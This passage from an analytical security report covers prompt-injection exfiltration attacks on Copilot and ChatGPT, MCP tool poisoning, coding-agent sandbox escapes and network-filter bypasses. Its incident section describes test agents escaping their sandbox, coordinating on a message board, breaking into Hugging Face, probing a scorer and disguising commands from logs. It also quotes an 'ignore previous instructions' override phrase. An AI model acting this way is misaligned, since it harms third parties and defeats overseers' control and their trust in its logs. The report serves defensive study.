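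Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open a link, but the employee still had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email.

Microsoft had several safeguards against such attacks, and EchoLeak got past each of them:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Detect hostile instructions in incoming text | The email read like ordinary business mail |
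| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed one way of writing a link |
| Browser policy | Load images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses |

Only the classifier had to interpret the email. The link filter and the browser policy were ordinary software with fixed rules, so external enforcement also failed in EchoLeak.

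Aim Security reported the Copilot flaw in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists no version number for the affected product. Copilot is a hosted service, so outsiders can't reinstall the old version to repeat the test.

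Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, although both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The scores therefore depend partly on judgement, and neither measures how many organisations were at risk.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system. This is too strong, since the only known thefts took place in researchers' own tests. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products. The researcher who writes Embrace The Red reported a zero-click leak in ChatGPT to OpenAI in early 2023 (*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*). He also reported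 the same problem in Bing Chat to Microsoft, which fixed it that May by restricting which images the page could load.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest that EchoLeak might have failed if Copilot had marked outside text and told the model not to follow instructions in it. This is doubtful, because marking text with delimiters has worked poorly in attack tests. Their proposals for stricter browser policies and access rules based on provenance seem more promising. But a provenance rule would have stopped EchoLeak only if Microsoft had treated displaying an answer as an action that could send data out.

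### The email attack on ChatGPT

The email with a 50% success rate that OpenAI reproduced in its post on prompt injection matches one published by the security company Radware. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes gathering information for a report. The user had connected Deep Research to a Gmail account.

As with EchoLeak, the attack sent the stolen data out inside a web address. But here the agent itself requested the address while running on OpenAI's servers, so the traffic never passed through the user's computer, and an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen it.

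Radware reports that the attack succeeded 100% of the time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran. If the true rate had been 50%, an unbroken run of successes would have been unlikely even in a small test:

```
5 successes in 5 tests:      0.5^5   =  3%
10 successes in 10 tests:    0.5^10  =  0.1%
```

So OpenAI and Radware probably tested different versions of the email or the product. Radware had several working versions and sent OpenAI a more reliable one the day after its first report. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran either.

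Radware's early attempts failed because the agent refused direct requests to send out personal data. The researchers kept revising the email, helped by the parts of the model's reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, until it worked reliably. This was an adaptive attack by outsiders without access to the model's weights. The 100% success rate applies to the final version of the email, and a typical hostile email would succeed much less often.

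Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. In January 2026, Radware (2026) announced a successor called ZombieAgent. ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's existing protections, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. It could also save the attacker's rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory, so that data would keep leaking in later conversations.

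### Safe Url

OpenAI says that most attacks of this kind fail because its safety training leads the agent to refuse, though it gives no figures. For attacks that get past this training, OpenAI uses Safe Url, a check outside the model that looks for information from the conversation that is about to reach a third party.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the check treats web addresses. A separate crawler records addresses that it finds on the public web, without access to any user's conversations or accounts. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records:

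```
address in the records       →  load it
address not in the records   →  warn the user, or tell the agent to try another site
```

A URL containing an employee's name and home address would have to be created during the attack, so the crawler is very unlikely to have recorded it. As with the labels in FIDES, rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

OpenAI decided that a list of trusted websites would not be enough. A trusted site may redirect the agent to a different one, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that users might click through them without thinking.

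Embrace The Red calls the new check a significant improvement but points out a remaining leak, which OpenAI also acknowledges. An attacker may learn something from which public address the agent chooses to load. This is an implicit flow, like the choice between two web pages that depends on the user's salary. If there are N addresses to choose from, one request can reveal at most

```
log2(N) bits          N = 2:  1 bit          N = 1,024:  10 bits
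```

An attacker would need many requests to steal a long document this way, but only one to steal the answer to a yes-or-no question. Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from loading the same address twice in a session, which would slow such a leak but not stop it completely.

The check also has to cover every route by which data can leave the product. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but Embrace The Red found that the macOS and iOS apps didn't use it. Radware found that ChatGPT restricted the addresses of displayed images, while Deep Research could open any address directly. OpenAI now applies Safe Url to searches and page visits in Deep Research, and to its Atlas browser. Even with full coverage, the check doesn't stop a hostile page from misleading the agent.

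### Tool poisoning

An attacker can also reach an agent through the tools its user installs. Each tool in the Model Context Protocol comes with a description of what it does and how to call it. The harness puts this description in the context window because the model needs it to use the tool.

Invariant Labs showed in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) that a tool's developer can hide instructions to the model in the tool's description, an attack it called tool poisoning. The user often sees only the tool's name or a short summary, while the model reads the full description.

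The company tested the attack on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In one experiment, it installed a tool described as adding two numbers. The agent read the user's private login keys and sent them to the tool's developer when it called the tool. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the call's full contents, so the user couldn't see the keys.

In another experiment, the agent had a trusted tool for sending email and a hostile tool for adding numbers, each from a different source. The hostile tool's description caused the agent to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent did not have to call the hostile tool for the attack to work.

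Suppose the user of the inbox assistant installs a currency converter. Its description sits in the same context window as the mail tool's, and the assistant may follow instructions in either one. Approving the converter therefore lets its developer influence how the assistant uses mail, which the user may not expect because the converter itself can't read mail. Willison regards this as a confused-deputy attack, since the hostile tool uses permissions that the user gave to another tool.

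Invariant Labs describes tool poisoning as a critical vulnerability in the protocol. It is better understood as a consequence of how agents use tools, because there is no single faulty line of code for a vendor to fix. Invariant Labs names Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier among the affected providers, but its notification presents experiments only on Cursor and does not report the number of attempts or any vendor's response. Invariant Labs also recommends its own security software as a remedy.

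Its other recommendations don't depend on that software. One is to show users the full description. Another is to make sure that the description doesn't change after approval, which a harness can do by storing a short fingerprint, or hash, of the text:

```
at approval:      saved = hash(description)
before each use:  if hash(description) differs from saved, block the tool
```

This prevents what Invariant Labs calls a rug pull, in which a developer offers a harmless tool and later changes its description. It doesn't help if the description was hostile from the start and the user approved it without noticing. It also doesn't cover the results the tool returns.

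Limits on the mail tool would help in both cases. For example, a rule that only the user may name a recipient would have blocked the redirected emails, no matter how the hostile description was worded.

A later flaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, also involved a change made after approval. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that an altered third-party add-on could cause the user's login credentials to be sent to a new destination without fresh approval. The flaw affected 13 integrations with outside services, although the researcher demonstrated it with only one test credential. On 30 November 2026, Docker released a fix that restricts credentials to the approved destinations.

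### Files that trusted programs act on

In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven ways around the restrictions on four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, say that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe, and did not have to break the sandbox itself.

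In one of the Cursor findings, for example, the agent was allowed to change files in the project folder, including the folder's copy of the Python interpreter. Cursor's Python extension ran outside the sandbox, and when it looked for available versions of Python, it ran the changed file. The agent's code then ran on the host, even though the sandbox had correctly confined the agent to the project folder.

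This is a confused-deputy failure. The extension, which is the deputy, has user permissions that the agent lacks, and it used them on the agent's behalf without detecting that the agent had written the file. Developers of such extensions assumed that the user controls the project folder, which was mostly reasonable before agents could write there.

If the agent is acting on a prompt injection, the agent and the extension are both confused deputies. The attacker's text misleads the agent into writing a file, which then misleads the extension. Better resistance to injection would make the first step harder, but an agent that wrote a dangerous file by mistake could still mislead the extension.

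The seven findings and the vendors' responses were as follows:

| Product | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An extension ran a Python file that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | An extension acted on settings for Git, a tool that tracks changes to code | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The editor ran commands listed in a project settings file | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
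| Codex | A list of safe commands approved a Git command by name, without checking its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker's privileged background program | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The editor ran tasks from a project settings file | Severity downgraded, no fix |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's list of forbidden operations was incomplete | Severity downgraded, no fix |

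Only four of the seven cases clearly involve a file that a trusted program later acted on: the three Cursor findings and the Antigravity settings file. Docker's background program was also a confused deputy, but the agent could contact it directly. The other two cases are gaps in lists of safe or forbidden operations. "Almost every case" is therefore an overstatement, although the pattern appears in products from different companies.

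Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid and praised their quality. It judged the flaws difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the developer, or get the developer to trust a project containing an indirect prompt injection. According to Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, Google issued no fix for this reason. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* also reports that Google did not patch the flaws, and includes Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned project is the everyday risk these agents introduce.

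Pillar has the better argument. Developers often open projects written by strangers, and a sandbox is supposed to protect them from anything hostile inside. Cursor and OpenAI also fixed flaws that an attacker would typically trigger through a prompt injection in a project. Google's assessment might still justify fixing other flaws first. Nobody has measured how often an injection in a project would get an agent to write the necessary file, so neither side can say how likely a successful attack is.

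Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval before an agent creates or changes settings that can start a program. This resembles NVIDIA's rule against changes to configuration files, but it is hard to list every file that needs protection. Cursor already protected Git's settings by location, but this failed because Git can also keep them in a folder with a different name.

They also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible. This works better because it doesn't depend on recognising the dangerous file. It applies the idea behind Biba's integrity model to the helper programs. However, an extension may stop working if it needs access outside the project folder.

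The post promotes a Pillar product that records which files an agent wrote and which programs later used them. Pillar therefore has a commercial interest in presenting sandboxes as inadequate, but the fixes and the bounty are good evidence that most of the flaws were real.

### Network filters that check less than they seem to

Vercel Sandbox runs agents' code in a Firecracker microVM and lets customers list the domains the code may contact. Vercel told customers that the sandbox denies everything else by default. In October 2026, the security startup AIR reported that data could still reach a server not on the list.

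Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, had described the filter for Vercel two months earlier. It runs on the host, where code in the microVM can't modify it. When the code opens an encrypted connection, the filter reads the requested server's name from the unencrypted opening message and compares it with the list. It also checks the IP address. If both are allowed, it normally passes the rest of the connection through without decrypting it.

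The filter therefore checks where a connection goes, but usually not what it contains or what the receiving server does next. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, AIR exploited the way servers handle digital certificates, the files that computers use to prove their identity. An approved server could be made to contact the attacker's server and pass on information:

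```
sandbox          →  approved server      checked and allowed
approved server  →  attacker's server    outside the filter's view
```

The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so the filter enforced its rule as written. But a customer who lists one approved domain probably expects data to stay with that domain, and the filter can't guarantee this. EchoLeak exploited a similar gap when an approved Microsoft service fetched an outside address. Tuttle had warned that a trusted service could become a relay.

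AIR's chief technology officer told Smalley that Vercel needed time because it was unclear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes from AIR alone. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

Vercel had invited outsiders to look for such problems. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes a two-week, $1 million challenge that included defeating the network filter, with up to $50,000 for a single report. AIR's flaw appeared to be longstanding, so it was probably present during the challenge. A heavily scrutinized product can evidently still have a serious gap, so a lack of published flaws is weak evidence of safety.

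The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that a sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, let code look up the addresses of websites even when it was set to have no network access. The security company BeyondTrust showed that these lookups could carry data into and out of the sandbox. Amazon called this intended behaviour and told customers who needed complete isolation to use another mode. Even so, customers can reasonably expect a setting for no network access to block these lookups.

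According to VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, the filter in Anthropic's Claude Code could approve a server name that looked permitted, and the operating system would then connect to a different server because it read the name differently.

A fix can also be incomplete. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes a flaw in the software that AgentCore customers use to install add-on packages. An attacker who could influence a package's name could run commands inside the sandbox and read temporary login credentials there. Amazon replaced a list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule, but BeyondTrust got around that too, and Amazon issued another fix in version 1.18.1. The Firecracker isolation was not broken. The credentials were exposed only if the customer used a vulnerable version,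 let untrusted text reach the installer and had given the sandbox an Amazon role with permissions of its own.

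## Incidents and counts from real use

Researchers who report a flaw usually show only that an attack works in their own tests. Evidence from real use comes from incidents and from counts of hostile text published where agents may read it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking ability, and the public record of this incident is unusually full.

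### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model trained to be persistent took part in the intrusion, and OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model.

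| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training get around the block on internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on call decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume after OpenAI rebuilds the service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a shared message board |
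| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unidentified AI system |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and gained full control of at least one server. They obtained passwords and other credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including a 731 MB file from a user's account. They went from running code on one machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

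Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried to analyse them with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it used an open model on its own machines instead.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

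OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If that means at least 20,000, at most 6% used the board and at most 3.5% joined the attack. More than half of the agents that used the board joined. Many of the others may never have found it, so the low percentages don't show that they would have declined to take part.

### What the agents wanted

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could apparently have passed the test without attacking anyone.

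METR's explanation fits the later stages better, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them. The motive may also have changed. On 8 July, agents were still asking each other for test material hosted on Hugging Face. An employee of the company told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

Faults in the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

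Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one misconfigured environment, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social media post a particular update time but provided no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward, so the model learned that going outside its permissions could work.

### A permitted service as a way out

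The boundary failed at an internal service for downloading software packages, which the sandbox's rules allowed the agents to contact. OpenAI reasonably permitted this because agents often need packages, and an internal service seemed safer than direct access to public collections.

An allowlist, a list of approved destinations, in effect lends an agent the reach of every service on it:

```
reach of the agent  =  destinations on the allowlist
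                       + whatever those destinations can contact for it
```

The approved Microsoft service in EchoLeak and the approved servers in AIR's attack on Vercel Sandbox created this kind of opening, and the inbox assistant's mail server would too. The package service also connected OpenAI's agents to one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate.

Stronger container isolation alone would not have closed this route. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their containers, but other agents had already reached the internet the day before.

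OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of the package service online early on 6 July and blocked the flaws it knew about. Less than two days later, agents reached the internet through it using a previously unknown flaw. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed the service from this environment. It now prohibits high-risk tests from reaching the internet even indirectly, and it is adding a second, independent layer of network controls. These measures are better than another repair because they don't depend on finding every flaw in a service that agents can attack.

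### No outside attacker

Neither OpenAI nor METR reports that an outsider's text caused the intrusion, so the case is evidence about sandboxes, not about how well agents resist prompt injection. Unlike the models tested in SandboxEscapeBench, these agents weren't told to escape their sandbox.

However, messages from other agents did affect the agents' behaviour. OpenAI lists them among the causes of the incident, and METR found that some agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Narisetty and colleagues have good reason to treat other agents' output as untrusted in their threat model. An attacker who could post on such a board might also be able to recruit agents, though this incident doesn't test that.

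The agents also lacked protections that OpenAI's customers get. In early experiments, OpenAI found that Codex's harness and system prompt could reduce attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of the level seen with simpler test prompts. It also found that the model that reviews Codex's actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

These results suggest that the same behaviour would be much rarer in ordinary use, but they don't rule it out. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave 7 of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that it then shared with the others.

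### Missed warnings and voluntary disclosure

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The clearest example is the June alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym. They saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that its incident-response leaders didn't understand the importance of the message board at the time.

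Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines, following a separate alert about its own systems. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for.

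Logs can also be unreliable when the agents under investigation try to change them. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR examined, but investigators can't treat an agent's transcript as a complete account of what it did.

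The public record depends heavily on what companies choose to release. METR took no payment for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could remove confidential information. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it considered whether harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some decisions about the text.

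The amount of material also limited METR's analysis. It had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied for much of the work on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents and acknowledges that these could take weeks or months. Unless companies have to disclose incidents, the number of published cases is a poor measure of how often agents leave their sandboxes. A company that monitors closely and publishes what it finds may look less safe than one that does neither.

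### Injections on the public web

Counts of prompt injections on websites include attempts that no agent has ever read. Google searched for injections in several snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. It first looked for common injection phrases, then used its Gemini model to judge the intent of the suspicious text, and then had people check the results.

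The later steps were necessary because most of the first matches were harmless, such as articles and research papers about prompt injection. Even a real injection may not be an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that site owners and contributors, as well as adversaries, can embed instructions. Google found pranks that changed an assistant's tone, requests to add useful context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and instructions for agents to stay away.

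Google also found a small number of injections meant to steal data and some meant to delete a user's files. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and Google thought the file-deletion example it examined was unlikely to work. It did not see significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

Google reports that detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a growth rate, not the share of web pages or injections that were malicious. Google doesn't give the number of detections for either month, so the increase could have been from 25 to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

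Google also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots. If February's snapshot contained 32% more pages than November's, the share of pages with malicious injections would not have changed. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a trend, and even weaker evidence for Google's prediction that attacks will soon grow in number and sophistication.

The scan probably missed some attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, pages that require a login, and private email, which was the channel used in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. A search for known phrases can also miss injections with new wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint, like Google, found no evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains, which it took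 as a sign of organised tooling.

Even a complete count of hostile pages would not measure successful attacks, because the number of agents that visit each page can range from none to many. Any harm also depends on whether those agents follow the page's instructions and have permission to carry them out.

### Hostile tools and skills

An attacker can reach an agent through a hostile tool that a user installs, without waiting for the agent to visit a page. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. They came from npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of agent skills and MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol.

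Prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious. It would be a serious mistake to read this as 22% of all MCP servers, or of the 542,207 components. Suppose Ox had examined 10,000 servers and flagged 100. The 22 with injections would then make up

```
22 / 100      =  22%     of the flagged servers
22 / 10,000   =  0.22%   of all the servers examined
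```

The magazine doesn't give the real numbers, so readers can't work out how likely a server is to be hostile. The result is more useful for deciding what to look for in a suspicious tool. Code that runs during installation or loading appeared in 16% of the flagged servers, fewer than had injections. Among flagged skills, 0% had such code and 26% had injections. A scanner that looks only for this kind of code would miss many of the hostile instructions.

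Ox also found that 82% of components (apparently counting only flagged MCP servers) were malicious in the first version it saw. Storing a fingerprint of a tool's description when the user approves it would not help with these, because there was no earlier harmless version. Ox found that 67%, including some of the same components, ran on the publisher's own machines, where users can't check the code.

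Snyk (2026), another security company, announced in February that it had found prompt injection in 36% of agent skills. It also said that a recently installed skill has a 13% chance of containing a critical security flaw. If both figures describe the same skills, at least 23% of skills had prompt injection but no critical flaw, so either many of the injections were minor or the 36% figure covers something broader. Snyk's figure can't be compared with Ox's 26%, which covers only skills that Ox had already flagged.

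None of these figures confirms a criminal theft or measures a financial loss. Even a company that wanted to report such losses would find them hard to count. If an injected instruction makes an agent send a file through its usual mail tool, the company's records may show only an authorised program performing a permitted action.

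## Where the comparison with memory safety holds and where it fails

Engineers took decades to contain attacks on program memory, and many researchers look to that history for guidance on prompt injection. Pant and colleagues take this comparison furthest, matching the parts of a conventional computer one by one with the parts of a language model. They call the match an isomorphism, which normally means that two things have exactly the same structure, but they also describe the analogy as explanatory and don't use it in their proof.

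Others borrow single ideas. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare prompt-injection defences with W^X, which stops a processor from running data as code. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity*, name a prompt filter after CFI, which limits a program to jumps in a graph computed in advance. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, treat an agent's sequence of tool calls as its control flow. The main proposals are:

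| Conventional software | Agent | Who proposes the match |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data in one memory | Instructions and data in one shared representation | Pant and colleagues |
| Canaries and address randomisation | Classifiers that look for injections | Pant and colleagues |
| W^X | Role tags or filters that should stop a model from obeying data | *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*; Pirch and colleagues |
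| W^X | A model architecture that separates instructions from data | Pant and colleagues |
| CFI | A priority order for the parts of a prompt | Alam and colleagues |
| CFI | A list of safe tools and the order in which to call them | Xu and colleagues |
| Parameterised queries | Separate inputs for instructions and data | The designers of StruQ |
| Memory-safe languages | A way of representing text that rules out the confusion, which nobody has yet invented | Pant and colleagues |

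Some existing agent designs come closer to CFI and memory-safe languages than these proposals. CaMeL fixes a plan of tool calls before the agent reads untrusted data, much as CFI fixes a control-flow graph before a program runs. Santos-Grueiro uses typed channels, which let untrusted text supply one checked value, such as a file path, for one field of a tool call.

### Lessons that carry over

In both buffer overflows and prompt injection, data shares a channel with the information that controls the system, and nothing in the channel keeps them apart. An attacker who can supply data therefore has a chance to take control. But a buffer overflow also requires a programming error, such as a missing length check. An agent mixes instructions and data in normal operation, so fixing bugs in the harness will not remove prompt injection.

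Adaptive attackers have beaten detection in both fields, but classifiers are a weaker defence than canaries. A classifier has to judge what text means, which a canary check does not, and rewording an injection is often enough to get it past the classifier. OpenAI compares screening for well-developed injections to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

Repeated attempts also weaken both address randomisation and a model's resistance to injection. Engineers can strengthen randomisation by a known amount, since each extra random bit doubles the expected number of guesses, but nobody has a comparable setting for a model. A wrong address guess tends to crash the program, which may alert its owner, while a failed injection may leave only an ordinary email summary. Failed tool calls may still be a sign of an attack. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a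 December 2025 post for the UK's NCSC, David C recommends watching for them because attackers usually have to refine their attacks.

The closest match is with data-only attacks. Suppose the assistant's plan is fixed before it reads a colleague's email:

```
read the email  →  find the address in it  →  send the agenda to that address
```

If an attacker changes the address, the agent sends them the agenda while still following every step of the plan. A check on the sequence of calls therefore finds nothing wrong, just as control-flow integrity (CFI) misses an attack that changes only a value in memory. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a related flaw in Claude Code, which ran a common network-testing command without asking the user. Hostile text in a code file could make the agent use this command to send out secret keys. The command was on the permitted list, and the harm came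 from the argument the agent gave it.

### Markers that a model only perceives

A processor enforces the W^X marker, but nothing enforces a role tag, and experiments with role probes suggest that models often rely more on the style of a text than on its tag. Even a marker that attackers can't forge, like *ASIDE*'s, doesn't stop a model from following instructions in the marked text. Pirch and colleagues accept that prompt-injection defences, unlike hardware-enforced W^X, are not a robust enforcement boundary.

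David C argues that data and instructions differ inherently in databases and processors, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. This is truer of databases than of processors. Early processors ran whatever bytes they reached, and engineers added the W^X marker later, so the lack of an enforced distinction in today's models doesn't prove that one can't be added. The greater difficulty is that enforcing the distinction would limit agents more than ordinary programs, which rarely need to run their input as code. Agents are useful largely because they act on what they read.

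Human language also lacks the exact grammar that makes parameterised queries work. "Please send the file to Dana" is a command when the user types it, but in an email that the user wants summarised, it is only text to summarise. If the user has asked the assistant to deal with the email, it is a command again. No parser can tell from the sentence alone whether it is a command, because that depends on what the user wants.

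### Patching a disposition

A programmer can often fix a buffer overflow by adding a length check, and can show that input of any length is safe. A model's tendency to follow injected text doesn't come from a faulty line of code that someone could correct, and retraining can't cover every possible wording.

People can sometimes edit a model's dispositions directly. Pant and colleagues cite work that traced refusals to a single direction in a model's hidden states. Removing this direction from the weights made models refuse much less, without retraining, though much of the reporting comes from blog posts. But no in-model defence tested so far makes a model ignore every wording of an injected instruction.

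Rules enforced outside the model are easier to improve safely than the model itself. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, narrowing the set of permitted actions keeps all earlier prohibitions in force, provided the software enforces them correctly. Retraining does not guarantee that earlier protections will last, because a model that learns to resist a new attack may become weaker against an old one.

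### The missing control-flow graph

Control-flow integrity (CFI) can compute its control-flow graph in advance because a program's code determines which jumps are possible. An agent has a list of tools, but the model chooses the order in which to call them as it works.

Add-on skills don't supply a graph either. Pirch and colleagues point out that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, though people often mistake it for a fixed workflow. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

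Suppose the user tells the assistant, "Do what my colleague asks in this email," and the colleague has asked it to move a meeting to Friday and send Dana the agenda. The assistant can't do its job unless the email determines its next action.

The harness can't draw a narrow graph for this task before the assistant reads the email. With 20 tools, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, and a graph that allows anything a colleague might ask for has to include nearly all of them. It would also let the assistant act on an emailed request for the salary file. If the harness draws the graph after the assistant has read the email, an attacker's text can influence the graph.

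Conventional software has a milder version of this problem when it loads new code while running. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with web browsers, which can identify a script's origin and limit what it may do. Agents have no reliable equivalent of either protection.

### Limiting what an email may decide

The harness doesn't have to predict what the email will ask for if it can limit what the email may decide. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a log from a failed software test. The log may supply the path of the file that needs repair, once trusted code has checked the path. It may not choose the tool, mark the repair as approved or trigger a second attempt. A policy for the colleague's email might look like this:

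```
meeting date       accept a valid date in the next month
recipient          accept a person in the company directory
choice of action   accept "move a meeting" or "send an agenda"
anything else      ask the user
```

The email can now trigger only a short list of actions, and none of them involves the salary file. An attacker who has taken over the colleague's account can still move meetings, so the list should include only actions whose misuse the user can tolerate. Checking that the email came from the colleague does not remove this risk because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, authentication establishes where a text came from, not whether it is safe.

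In a test of Santos-Grueiro's system on 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action got through, but the agent safely completed only 231 tasks (58%). A system with that completion rate is hard to use, whether the policy or the model's own mistakes caused the failures.

Typed channels resemble memory-safe languages in that they exclude a whole class of bad values without needing to recognise an attack. But a memory-safe language protects every buffer automatically, while someone has to write a policy for each field of each tool. A typed field can also hold a valid but wrong value, such as the wrong date, and types work poorly for free text. A code change or a database command can do harm even in the right field, so Santos-Grueiro requires separate authorisation for the exact effect of each.

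### Prompt Control-Flow Integrity

Alam and colleagues divide each request into system, developer, user and retrieved text, in descending order of priority. Their filter scores the user's text and the retrieved text for suspicious phrases. It then removes markers that imitate a privileged role, and blocks the request if lower-priority text contains a phrase from a forbidden list, such as an instruction to ignore previous instructions.

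The researchers tested the filter on 50 harmless requests and 100 attacks. It blocked every attack and no harmless requests, and typically took 0.04 milliseconds. These results are weak evidence of security, because the researchers chose both the attacks and the filter's forbidden phrases. Even if the harmless requests were a random sample, finding no false alarms in 50 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. Without a filter, the pass-through rate is 100% by definition, so that comparison doesn't show that a model would have obeyed the attacks.

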